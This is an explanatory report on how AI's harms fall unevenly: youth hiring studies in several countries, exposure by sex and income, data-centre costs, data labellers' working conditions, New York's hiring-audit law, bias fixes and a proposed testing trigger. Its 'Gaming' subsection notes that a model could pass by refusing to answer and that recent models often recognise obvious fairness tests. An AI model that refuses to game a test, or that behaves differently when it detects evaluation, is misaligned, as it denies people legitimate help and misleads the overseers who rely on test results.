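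No company's safety framework could have caught this harm, because a public body ran the system for its own use. The EU's rules for high-risk systems will cover such software, but a public authority that already uses it may have until August 2030 to comply.

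## Statistics on jobs, access and costs by sex, age, income and country

If an accounting firm stops hiring graduates because a chatbot now does most of their first year's work, it has not rejected anyone in particular, so nobody can sue and no incident database will record the loss. Researchers can find the loss only by comparing large groups, such as younger and older workers in the same occupations. Population statistics can also show who uses AI and who lives beside the data centres that run it. But they rarely establish a cause, and a gap between groups may be a harm, a missed benefit or only a difference in exposure, meaning that AI could affect one group more, for better or worse.

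### Young workers in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) provides the best-known figures on age. It uses monthly records from the payroll company ADP for 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, based on GPT-4's ratings of how far a language model could take over each occupation's tasks.

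Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations. It rose by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is therefore

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 19%

About half of the 19% gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and total employment at ages 22 to 25 fell by only 1.9%, so the gap doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and employment across all ages grew by about 6%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so the overall figure hides what happened to them, just as an average harm rate can hide harm to a small group.

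Employers mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had. Young people in the occupations most exposed to AI became less likely to leave their jobs, by at least as much as those in the least exposed occupations. The declines in employment were concentrated in occupations where people use Anthropic's Claude mainly to automate tasks, not in those where they use it mainly for help with their own work, which is some evidence that AI is responsible.

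Other explanations are possible. Exposed occupations may have suffered more from high interest rates. *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) reports research suggesting that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations again, allowing for such differences. The table gives their results for ages 22 to 25, at firms in the data since 2018, with 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

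| Differences allowed for | Gap in employment growth (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.9 | 10.8 to 25.0 |
| Interest rates | 17.8 | 9.8 to 25.8 |
| Working from home | 15.2 | 6.2 to 24.2 |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 | −1.3 to 19.5 |
| All three | 8.0 | −3.2 to 19.2 |

Interest rates and remote work explain little of the gap, but education explains about half, and the rest could be due to chance. This is hard to interpret. Graduates' prospects may have worsened for reasons unrelated to AI, or AI may be replacing the kind of knowledge people learn at university. In the second case, controlling for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which favours the second explanation.

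Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive, not causal. The more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic, and the gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys.

### Evidence from other countries

Hiring in France shows a similar pattern. In *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026), Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues compared permanent hires across occupations. They used administrative records from January 2019 to March 2026, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. A language model rated how well AI could do each occupation's tasks, considering the expertise, physical presence and human contact the work needs.

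From November 2022 to March 2026, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5% in the least exposed. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) adds that this gap of 20.8 percentage points shrinks with age, to 3.8 points in an older group. Le Monde Informatique reports a loss of about 75,000 permanent hires a year in the most exposed occupations. If that figure covers the whole 28.3% fall, these occupations would have lost about 20,000 of those hires even if their hiring had fallen by only 7.5%, as it did in the least exposed ones. By this comparison, AI could explain at most the other 55,000.

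Young people's departures from permanent jobs also fell, by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. If one of the most exposed occupations used to hire 100 young people a year and lose 100, it would now hire about 72 and lose 77. Its young workforce would shrink by only 5 a year, even though it hired 28 fewer people. The harm falls on people looking for a first permanent job.

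The French researchers also used a survey in which firms reported how much they use AI. Total employment at heavy users did not differ significantly from that at other firms. In *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand*, Aghion, Bunel and colleagues (2025) compared French firms before and after they adopted AI. Employment and sales rose after adoption, although employment fell when firms used AI for some purposes, such as administrative work.

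Comparing firms ties the result to actual use of AI, which rating occupations can't do. But firms that adopt AI might have grown anyway. They may also take customers from competitors, which then hire fewer people. A firm can also grow while hiring fewer beginners, so these results don't contradict the findings on age.

The Canadian evidence is weaker. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a Statistics Canada study by Mehdi and Frenette (2026), found that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. The study could not separate AI's effects from those of the pandemic's aftermath, population change and trade tensions with the United States. MoneySense summarized a later Statistics Canada study of hiring under the headline *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*.

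The Bank of Canada, however, found that unemployment risk had risen in highly exposed occupations since 2019, mainly because unemployed people had more trouble finding work in them. Layoffs and resignations stayed about equal across occupations. *The Weakest Link*, from the Centre for the Study of Living Standards, attributes part of the weakness in Canada's youth job market to a local cause, a rapid rise in temporary residents, which probably increased competition for the jobs young people usually get.

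In 2025, 35% of workers in Norway used generative AI at work, the highest share in Europe, compared with an EU average of 15%. Even so, a study described in Norwegian SciTech News' *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet* (2026) found no evidence that young workers were especially vulnerable. It used three methods to compare young workers in occupations more and less exposed to AI, before and after the technology became widely available. By contrast, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that young people in Sweden were having more trouble getting jobs exposed to AI, while older workers' employment in those jobs rose. The researchers attributed the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

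The OECD's *Young people, labour markets and AI* (2026) points out that young people's position began to worsen before language models became popular. AI therefore can't be the original cause, though it may have made things worse since. The American and French gaps are large and shrink with age, as one would expect if AI were replacing beginners' work, but nobody has yet shown how much of either gap AI caused.

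### Exposure by sex and national income

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, estimates how many people have jobs that generative AI could change. In *Generative AI and Jobs* (2025), Gmyrek, Berg and colleagues scored the tasks in each occupation using language models and the judgements of workers and experts, then combined the scores with employment statistics from many countries.

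About a quarter of the world's workers are in an occupation with some exposure to AI. The share is 34% in high-income countries and 11% in low-income ones, where more people farm or do other physical work. The most exposed category, which consists largely of clerical jobs, accounts for 4.7% of women's employment and 2.4% of men's, according to the ILO. In high-income countries, these shares are 9.6% and 3.5%.

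These figures measure only exposure to AI. The ILO expects AI to transform most of these jobs, not eliminate them, and some workers will gain. A working paper from the think tank Bruegel found that women, younger people and the highly educated in Europe hold jobs that are more exposed to AI. But within the same occupation, AI raises productivity most for less experienced or less skilled workers, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Exposure to generative artificial intelligence in the European labour market*.

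Exposure to AI is more worrying when workers would struggle to recover from losing a job. Manning and Aguirre (2026), cited in Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market*, combined exposure with workers' savings, age, transferable skills and local job markets to assess which groups and places could adapt. About 6.1 million American workers had both high exposure and little capacity to adapt, and 86% of them were women, many in clerical jobs. Software developers are also highly exposed, but they tend to have more savings and more options. These findings are a forecast of who would suffer if employers cut jobs, not a count of people who have suffered.

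### Who uses AI

Unequal use of AI can mean that some people miss out on its benefits. Microsoft estimated that 22.9% of working-age people in richer countries and 13.1% in poorer ones used generative AI in the first half of 2025. In the second half, the figures were 24.7% and 14.1%. The gap grew from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points but barely changed in relative terms, with people in richer countries about 1.75 times as likely to use AI in both periods.

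Anthropic compares each country's use of Claude with its population:

usage index = country's share of Claude use ÷ its share of working-age people

In the usage index from Anthropic's September 2025 report, a value of 1 means that a country's share of use matches its share of population. Singapore scored about 4.6 and India about 0.27. Across countries, 1% higher income per person was associated with about 0.7% higher use. The index covers only Anthropic's products, and it counts conversations rather than people, so a few heavy users can raise a country's score.

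Low use of AI does not always mean that people are missing out, because some have no need for a chatbot and those who don't use one avoid any bad medical advice it might give. A study of Latin America by the ILO and the World Bank gives better evidence of lost benefits, because it counted jobs in which AI could help but workers lacked the digital access to use it. There were up to 17 million such jobs, nearly half of all the jobs in which AI could help.

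The gap between men's and women's use of ChatGPT depends on who is counted. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and early 2024, and found that women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used ChatGPT for work. OpenAI and academic economists reported in 2025 that among ChatGPT users whose first names suggest a sex, the share with typically feminine names had risen from 37% in January 2024 to 52% by mid-2025. The second figure is more recent and covers all consumer use, so women may have caught up in general while still using AI less at work. The Danish workers often said that employers' restrictions or a lack of training kept them from using ChatGPT, and an employer could remove both barriers.

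Few figures on AI use are broken down by household income, but education is a rough proxy. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 18% of American adults with a high-school education or less had used ChatGPT, compared with about half of those with a university degree.

### Who pays for data centres

The costs of running AI can fall on people who never use it. PJM, an American grid operator that serves 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, pays power plants to be available when demand peaks. Its independent monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to these payments for the year from June 2025. That is about $139 per resident, although businesses pay part of it. The total includes data centres that don't run AI.

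Such increases take a larger share of income from poorer households. An extra $180 a year on electricity bills is 1.2% of a $15,000 income but 0.3% of a $60,000 income. This is a measured cost, unlike most of the effects on jobs. Giving more weight to poorer households' losses would make the inequality larger still.

Pollution from data centres is more local. In Memphis, Tennessee, xAI installed gas turbines to power its Colossus data centre, near the historically Black neighbourhood of Boxtown. The Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the project, counted as many as 35 turbines in 2025, when the county had permitted none of them. The county approved 15 that July. Tests for the city found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they did not measure ozone, which forms partly from turbine emissions. The turbines added another source of pollution near residents who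 had no say beforehand, but nobody has shown how much illness it caused.

*The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Ren and colleagues, 2024) modelled how pollution spreads from power plants, backup generators and chip factories. It projected that American data centres could cost the public more than $20 billion a year in illness and early deaths by the end of the decade. The cost per household could be 200 times higher in the worst-affected communities, which tend to be poor, than in the least affected. These results are projections and the ratio compares extremes, so they are better evidence of where to measure pollution than of how many people have become ill.

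### Data workers

Developers also depend on people, many of them in poorer countries, who label text and images for training. In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *Time* that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama to label descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and self-harm. OpenAI needed the labels for a filter that would keep such material out of ChatGPT's answers. The contracts set Sama's rate at $12.50 an hour, but the Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour. Sama replied that its rate also covered costs such as buildings and managers, and that workers could earn more than *Time* reported.

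Four workers told Perrigo that the texts had mentally scarred them. The largest set of medical findings comes from a related job, moderating Facebook posts for the same contractor. In 2024 a Kenyan doctor diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in more than 140 people who had done that work. They were suing over their working conditions, so we can't tell from their diagnoses how common the disorder is among all moderators, let alone among people who label data for AI. Nobody can calculate a rate of harm for data workers because there is no reliable count of them.

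The evidence nevertheless shows harm to particular people, not just exposure, and the harm came from work on a safety measure. The filter protected ChatGPT's users, most of whom lived in richer countries than the workers who read the material to build it. A system card that reported only the fall in harmful answers would omit the harm to those workers.

### Which institutions should act

A safety framework works by testing a model before release, but no such test exists for effects on jobs. Suppose AI halves the time an audit takes. Accounting firms will need half as many hours of work if clients buy the same number of audits, but just as many hours as before if lower prices lead clients to buy twice as many. The developer can measure how fast the model works, but not how clients and employers will respond. Economists with millions of payroll records still can't say how much of the fall in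 young people's employment was caused by AI, or which company's model was responsible.

The French firms that adopted AI grew, and inexperienced workers often gain the most from using it, so a company that delayed releasing a model to protect beginners might hurt some of them.

Governments also have the advantage that they can help workers without establishing what caused their difficulties. A subsidy for hiring apprentices helps a 23-year-old who can't find a first job, whether the reason is AI, interest rates or remote work. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), by DG Trésor at the French finance ministry, calls for public support for firms adopting AI and for workers who have to change occupation. Voters can also reverse a government's decision on how much to tax those who gain from AI, which they can't do with a company's policy.

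The case for involving developers begins with what they know. OpenAI and Anthropic can see people moving from asking for help with a task to handing it over, long before the change appears in employment records. Developers already test models on professional work, and Anthropic has a threshold for models that could replace its own researchers. With public statistics on who does which job, a developer could estimate before release

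group's exposure = Σ (share of the group in each occupation × share of that occupation's tasks the model can do)

If the result rose sharply for women in clerical jobs, the developer could warn governments months before any effect showed up in payroll data. A requirement to publish this figure would suit a safety framework much better than one to halt a release, because high exposure may turn out to be beneficial.

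National policy is also weakest when the losses fall in another country. If an American company replaces a call centre in Manila with software, American taxpayers receive most of the gain, and the Philippine government has to support the workers with less revenue. Development aid could cover the shortfall, but no rule requires the countries that gain to provide it.

A developer controls its data workers' contracts and chooses where its data centres go. It doesn't need to forecast the economy to set a minimum wage, limit how long workers read violent material and pay for their treatment. Kenyan labour law could require these protections, but a contractor can move the work to a country with weaker rules, so obligations on the developer are more likely to last. Because these obligations don't depend on what a model can do, they fit better in purchasing rules than in a framework about dangerous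 abilities.

Local regulators already have the authority to act on power and pollution. In July 2025 Ohio's utilities commission approved rules for the state's largest data-centre region that make new data centres pay for at least 85% of the electricity capacity they reserve, even if they use less. This keeps other customers from paying for power lines built for a data centre that never needs them, and it doesn't require anyone to assess whether the AI models run there are safe.

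## Trials of remedies and their side effects

The clearest sign that publicity can reduce unequal harm came after Gender Shades, the 2018 test of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. Seven weeks before the results became public, the researchers sent Microsoft, IBM and Face++ a copy of the paper that did not name the companies. They borrowed this practice from computer security, where people who find a flaw usually give the company time to fix it before announcing it. By August 2018 all three companies had released new versions, and researchers repeated the test on the same portraits, adding software from Amazon and Kairos.

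| Company | Error for darker women, 2017 | Error for darker women, 2018 | Gap between worst and best group, 2017 | Gap between worst and best group, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

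The gaps shrank because the software improved for the group with the highest error rates. Error rates for lighter-skinned men changed by at most 0.3 percentage points, and each company's overall error rate fell by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. Amazon and Kairos, which Gender Shades had not named, had gaps about as wide as those the other three companies started with. This suggests that being named made a difference, but nobody knows how much Amazon and Kairos had improved since 2017.

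In its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the rate found independently. IBM had counted only the answers that its software gave with more than 99% confidence.

The improvement also did not extend to the closely related task of checking whether two photographs show the same person. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 programs that do this and found false matches 10 to 100 times more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the program.

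### New York City's hiring-tool law

Public audits are voluntary, but New York City made bias audits compulsory for some hiring software in July 2023. Employers may not use an automated hiring tool in the city without a bias audit and certain notices to applicants, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law.

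An independent auditor must calculate an impact ratio each year for every sex, every racial or ethnic group and every combination of the two:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Federal agencies have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. The city's law requires a test but sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool.

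Few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched for documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. This doesn't prove the other employers broke the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. So one employer could need an audit for software that another can use without one.

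Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. Fines can reach $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, but a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit could help the people suing.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. These low ratios appeared only when auditors compared racial groups or combinations of race and sex, not when they compared men with women.

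The audits were often poor evidence. One auditor tested a tool on scores from a random number generator, which can't show how the tool treats people. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, so an employer can rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. Auditors may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, and they often left out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

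The most common problem was missing information, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a is the number of known applicants from a group, s is the number selected and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown, the group's true selection rate lies between

s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 Black applicants and 50% of the most-selected group. The published ratio is 0.9. If 50 more applicants did not state their race, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.6 (45 ÷ 150 ÷ 0.5) to about 1.27 (95 ÷ 150 ÷ 0.5). By this method, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case, where all the unknown applicants belong to the group in question. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants are assumed to have the same mix of groups as the known ones.

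Enforcement was weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the state comptroller's review of the city's work up to June 2025. The city had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. When the staff rang the city's helpline to complain about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached DCWP. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations. By November 2026 it had more money, more staff and a new data analysis division, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026).

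The law led some employers to avoid the tools altogether, even without enforcement, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Whether this helped applicants depends on what replaced the software. Human recruiters also discriminate, as the experiments with invented résumés showed, and no law requires an audit of them.

The city therefore doesn't know whether its law has reduced discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to file audits with the regulator, keep old audits available and include more groups in them. New York's audits do not cover age, so they would not have tested the main claim in the Workday lawsuit.

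### Technical fixes

The cheapest technical fix, telling a model not to discriminate, failed in realistic hiring prompts. Karvonen and Marks, who demonstrated that failure, tried editing the model's internal signals instead. The method has three steps:

1. Run the model on texts that differ only in the apparent race or sex of the person, and record its internal activity, a long list of numbers.
2. Find the direction in which the two sets of numbers differ on average. This direction represents race or sex inside the model.
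3. While the model judges real applicants, set the strength of that signal to the same middle value for everyone.

If h is the internal activity, v is the direction (with length 1) and t is the middle value, the edited activity is

h′ = h + (t − h·v)v

Every applicant then has the same value, t, along v, and the rest of the activity is unchanged. In the realistic prompts, editing reduced gaps of up to 12 points to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1. The models kept most of their general ability.

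This is the strongest result so far for a fix tested in realistic conditions, but it covers only hiring decisions, two racial groups and two sexes. An employer who rents a model over the internet can't edit its internal activity, so the developer would have to make the edit. The edit would also be dangerous in medicine, where a model often needs to know the patient's sex.

Another approach changes how a model learns. Ordinary training minimises the average error, which gives small groups little influence. Worst-group training instead minimises

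the largest L_g across all groups g

where L_g is the average error for group g. After each round, the method gives more weight to the groups with the most errors, so the model concentrates on them next.

Shiori Sagawa and colleagues tested worst-group training in 2019 on models that classified celebrities' hair in photographs as blond or not blond. Fewer than 1% of the training photographs showed blond men. An ordinary model correctly classified about 95% of all the photographs but only 41% of those of blond men. Worst-group training raised accuracy for blond men to about 88% and lowered overall accuracy to about 92%.

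Worst-group training worked only when the researchers also stopped the model from memorising its training examples. A large model can classify every training photograph correctly, including those of blond men, which leaves no worst group to improve. The model still makes mistakes on new photographs. The method also normally requires a group label for each training example. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because a chatbot's answers are rarely just right or wrong and its users seldom state their ethnicity or income.

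### Safety measures that harm some groups

Some safety measures themselves cause unequal harm. Examples in Silva and Oduro's review include toxicity filters and training to remove toxic language or follow human preferences.

In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues trained a filter on a widely used collection of labelled tweets. The filter flagged 46% of inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in English associated with white speakers. The bias came from the people who had labelled the tweets. Raters were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was in. A company that uses such a filter to protect Black users from abuse could end up deleting those users' posts.

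Albert Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that common techniques for removing toxic language from a model made it worse at processing African American English than at processing English associated with white speakers. The model had learned to avoid harmless words and phrases that often appeared in texts labelled toxic.

Age checks protect children but make larger errors for some people. In 2024 NIST tested six programs that estimate age from a photograph, and their errors were almost always larger for female faces. Suppose a service treats anyone whose estimated age is under 18 as a child, and its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 years for male faces and 4 for female faces. It would unnecessarily restrict about 25% of 20-year-old men and 31% of 20-year-old women. It would also mistake about 25% of 16-year-old boys and 31% of 16-year-old girls for adults, leaving them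 without the protections meant for children.

A service can let adults correct the mistake with an identity document. This helps less in places where many people, often the poorest, have no such document.

Attempts to make image generators show more varied people have sometimes overcorrected. In 2022 OpenAI changed DALL-E 2 to show more varied people when a prompt did not specify race or sex. Users were then 12 times more likely to say that its images included people of diverse backgrounds. In February 2024 Google's Gemini, which had been tuned with a similar aim, produced pictures of Black and Asian people as German soldiers in the Second World War. Google explained that it had not allowed for prompts that should clearly not show a range of people, and it stopped the model from generating images of people for about six months.

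Measuring bias can also put people at risk, because testers need records of ethnicity, age or income that someone could use to target them. Raman and colleagues warn that non-citizens and queer people can't always safely reveal who they are, and recommend collecting as little of this data as possible and keeping it apart from other data. After Gender Shades, IBM built a more varied collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, whose users had never agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset. Testers can avoid much of this by paying informed volunteers, as those running the British police test did on a small scale.

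### Duties for providers and deployers

Because each fix works in some settings and fails in others, Raman and colleagues propose rules about information rather than results. They divide the work between providers, who make a general-purpose model available, and deployers, who build it into a product or use it in their organisation.

A provider would have to study how its training choices affect different groups, for instance which biases survive when another company adapts the model. It would also have to disclose which organisations use the model and for what, because one model can serve thousands of employers and landlords. A person it underrates could lose a job, a flat and a university place for the same reason, and each organisation would see only its own decision.

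A deployer would disclose which groups its users belong to, what the system remembers about them and what they use it for. Sensitive details could go only to auditors and regulators. The company's staff and outsiders would test the system before and after release, using both real and invented cases.

They object to fixed limits on results, such as a minimum impact ratio, only for general-purpose models, and accept that laws on particular uses can set such limits. They also want duties to depend on how severe a harm could be, whether people can avoid the system, how widely it is used and who bears the harm. A small company with a minor product would have less to do than a large provider.

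The two trials of disclosure only partly support this proposal. Gender Shades worked without a legal duty to disclose, but independent researchers ran the test, chose the groups and named the companies. New York left most of those choices to employers, and most employers published nothing.

### A trigger tied to group results

A trigger could add a duty to act, which rules about disclosure lack. It can also respect the objection to universal limits if it covers only named uses in which people broadly agree on what counts as harm. One version, for a chatbot that gives medical advice and ranks job applicants, could have these rules:

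| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Groups | 40 groups: 3 genders, 4 age bands, 6 ethnic groups, 4 income bands, 10 regions and 13 combinations, such as girls aged 13 to 17 |
| Medical test | 1,500 unrelated questions per group, written by its members; at most 7 seriously harmful answers |
| Hiring test | 6,000 pairs of otherwise identical applicants per comparison, in realistic prompts; a gap in selection rates below 2 points, even at the far end of the 95% interval |
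| Second medical test | For any group that fails, 3,000 new questions; at most 19 seriously harmful answers |
| Action | The developer publishes every group's result and switches off the failing use for all users until the model passes with new questions |

The medical limits require the upper end of each group's 95% interval to stay below 1%. Seven harmful answers in 1,500 give a rate of 0.47%, and the interval reaches 0.96%. An eighth harmful answer would push the upper end above 1%.

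The second test prevents false alarms. If the true harm rate were 0.2% in every group, each group would have about a 1% chance of failing the first test, but with 40 independent groups, the chance that at least one failed would be 38%. That group would be very unlikely to fail again on 3,000 new questions. The second test does little to help a bad model pass, because a group with a true rate of 1% would pass at least one of the two tests only about 4% of the time.

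In the hiring test, 6,000 pairs would give a margin of about 0.6 points if a model's answers varied as much as GPT-3.5-turbo's. That model favoured white names by 2.12 points, so it would probably have failed. The models that Karvonen and Marks edited would usually have passed. The test uses matched pairs instead of New York's impact ratios to isolate the effect of the name. Morla and colleagues note that such tests can't replace an audit of an employer's real applicants.

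#### Cost

The medical test costs less than one might expect for 40 groups, because each person belongs to several. An older woman in Kenya counts towards the totals for her sex, age, ethnicity, income and region. With careful recruitment, 15,000 questions could cover the 27 single-trait groups, and the 13 combinations would add at most 19,500. If each question costs $2 to write and paying five people to rate the answer costs $2.50, the total is 34,500 × $4.50, or about $155,000. Having a doctor also check every answer, at $20 each, would add $690,000. The hiring test needs no raters and costs far less.

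A developer of leading models could easily afford this testing, but a small company could not. A small company could rely on the provider's results if it used the model unchanged, or limit its own testing to whatever it had altered.

Delay is a more serious side effect. Suppose a new model halves the rate of harmful medical answers in every group, but one group's rate falls only from 4% to 2%, which is still above the limit. Switching off medical advice in the new model would leave people with the old one, which is worse for every group. The rule therefore needs an exception that lets a model replace its predecessor if it does better for every group, and gives the developer a fixed period, such as 90 days, to bring the remaining groups below the limit.

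#### Gaming

A developer could pass the medical test by making its model refuse to answer, so testers would have to count unjustified refusals as failures. The developer could also train the model on the test, since one solved example is enough to raise scores on the BBQ benchmark. Outside testers would therefore need to write new questions each time and keep them secret. They would also have to test the model with the settings customers get, to prevent the kind of selective counting that made IBM's error look small.

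Developers should not choose their own auditors. In New York, one auditor stated whether tools had "passed" its standards even when demographic data were missing for most applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published case in which it had failed a tool. A regulator could assign auditors at random and pay them from a fee on developers. Developers also should not decide whether the rule covers them. Coverage should depend on something a regulator can check, such as the number of users.

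Some gaming would remain. Recent models often recognise obvious fairness tests, and realistic prompts make this harder without ruling it out.

#### Choice of groups

Forty groups are a small fraction of the 2,880 possible combinations of these traits, and a developer might improve results only for the groups in the test. Ethnic categories also differ between countries, so a list written in the United States would probably omit caste. Affected communities could nominate some of the 13 combinations, and testers could choose others at random each year without telling the developer. Very small groups might still not be able to supply 1,500 independent questions, and the rule would have to rely on interviews and complaints for them instead.

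A trigger limited to medicine and hiring raises the same problem, because it would miss any disparities in everyday activities. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) looks for disparities in those activities, noting that well-known audits examine settings such as hiring and child protection.

The limits are also open to challenge. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) found that a bias threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another, and recommends resetting it for each system. A rate of 1% may be reasonable for bad advice about a cold but far too high for advice that could cause an overdose. A regulator would have to set a limit for each use and revise it as evidence accumulated.

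#### Discrimination law

American law restricts how a company may close a gap. Since 1991 it has barred employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex. In 2009 the Supreme Court ruled against New Haven for throwing out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because of their racial pattern. A trigger that demanded equal selection rates among real applicants could push employers towards illegal adjustments.

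Matched pairs largely avoid the conflict between equal results for groups and equal treatment of individuals. The two applicants in a pair have identical qualifications, so a model closes the gap by ignoring the name, as equal treatment requires. The medical limit requires only that no group's harm rate exceeds 1%, not that all groups have equal results. Worst-group training carries more legal risk than editing out the signal for race, because it uses people's race to decide which errors count most, while editing treats all applicants alike.

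Political opposition could still grow. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes a June 2026 federal memo arguing that enforcing disparate-impact rules contradicts the main employment discrimination statute. A rule based on matched pairs would be easier to defend against that argument because it concerns different treatment of identical people.

Publication creates a harder legal problem. If the trigger requires a developer to publish a bad result, people harmed by the model can use that result in court, which gives the developer a reason to test as little as possible. *Null Compliance* notes that no federal body has offered employers protection from lawsuits over audits that a local law requires. Full protection would take away the victims' evidence. A narrower option is to copy the procedure used for Gender Shades. The auditor would send the results to the developer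 and the regulator, give the developer a few weeks to correct the fault, and then publish both the original and new results.
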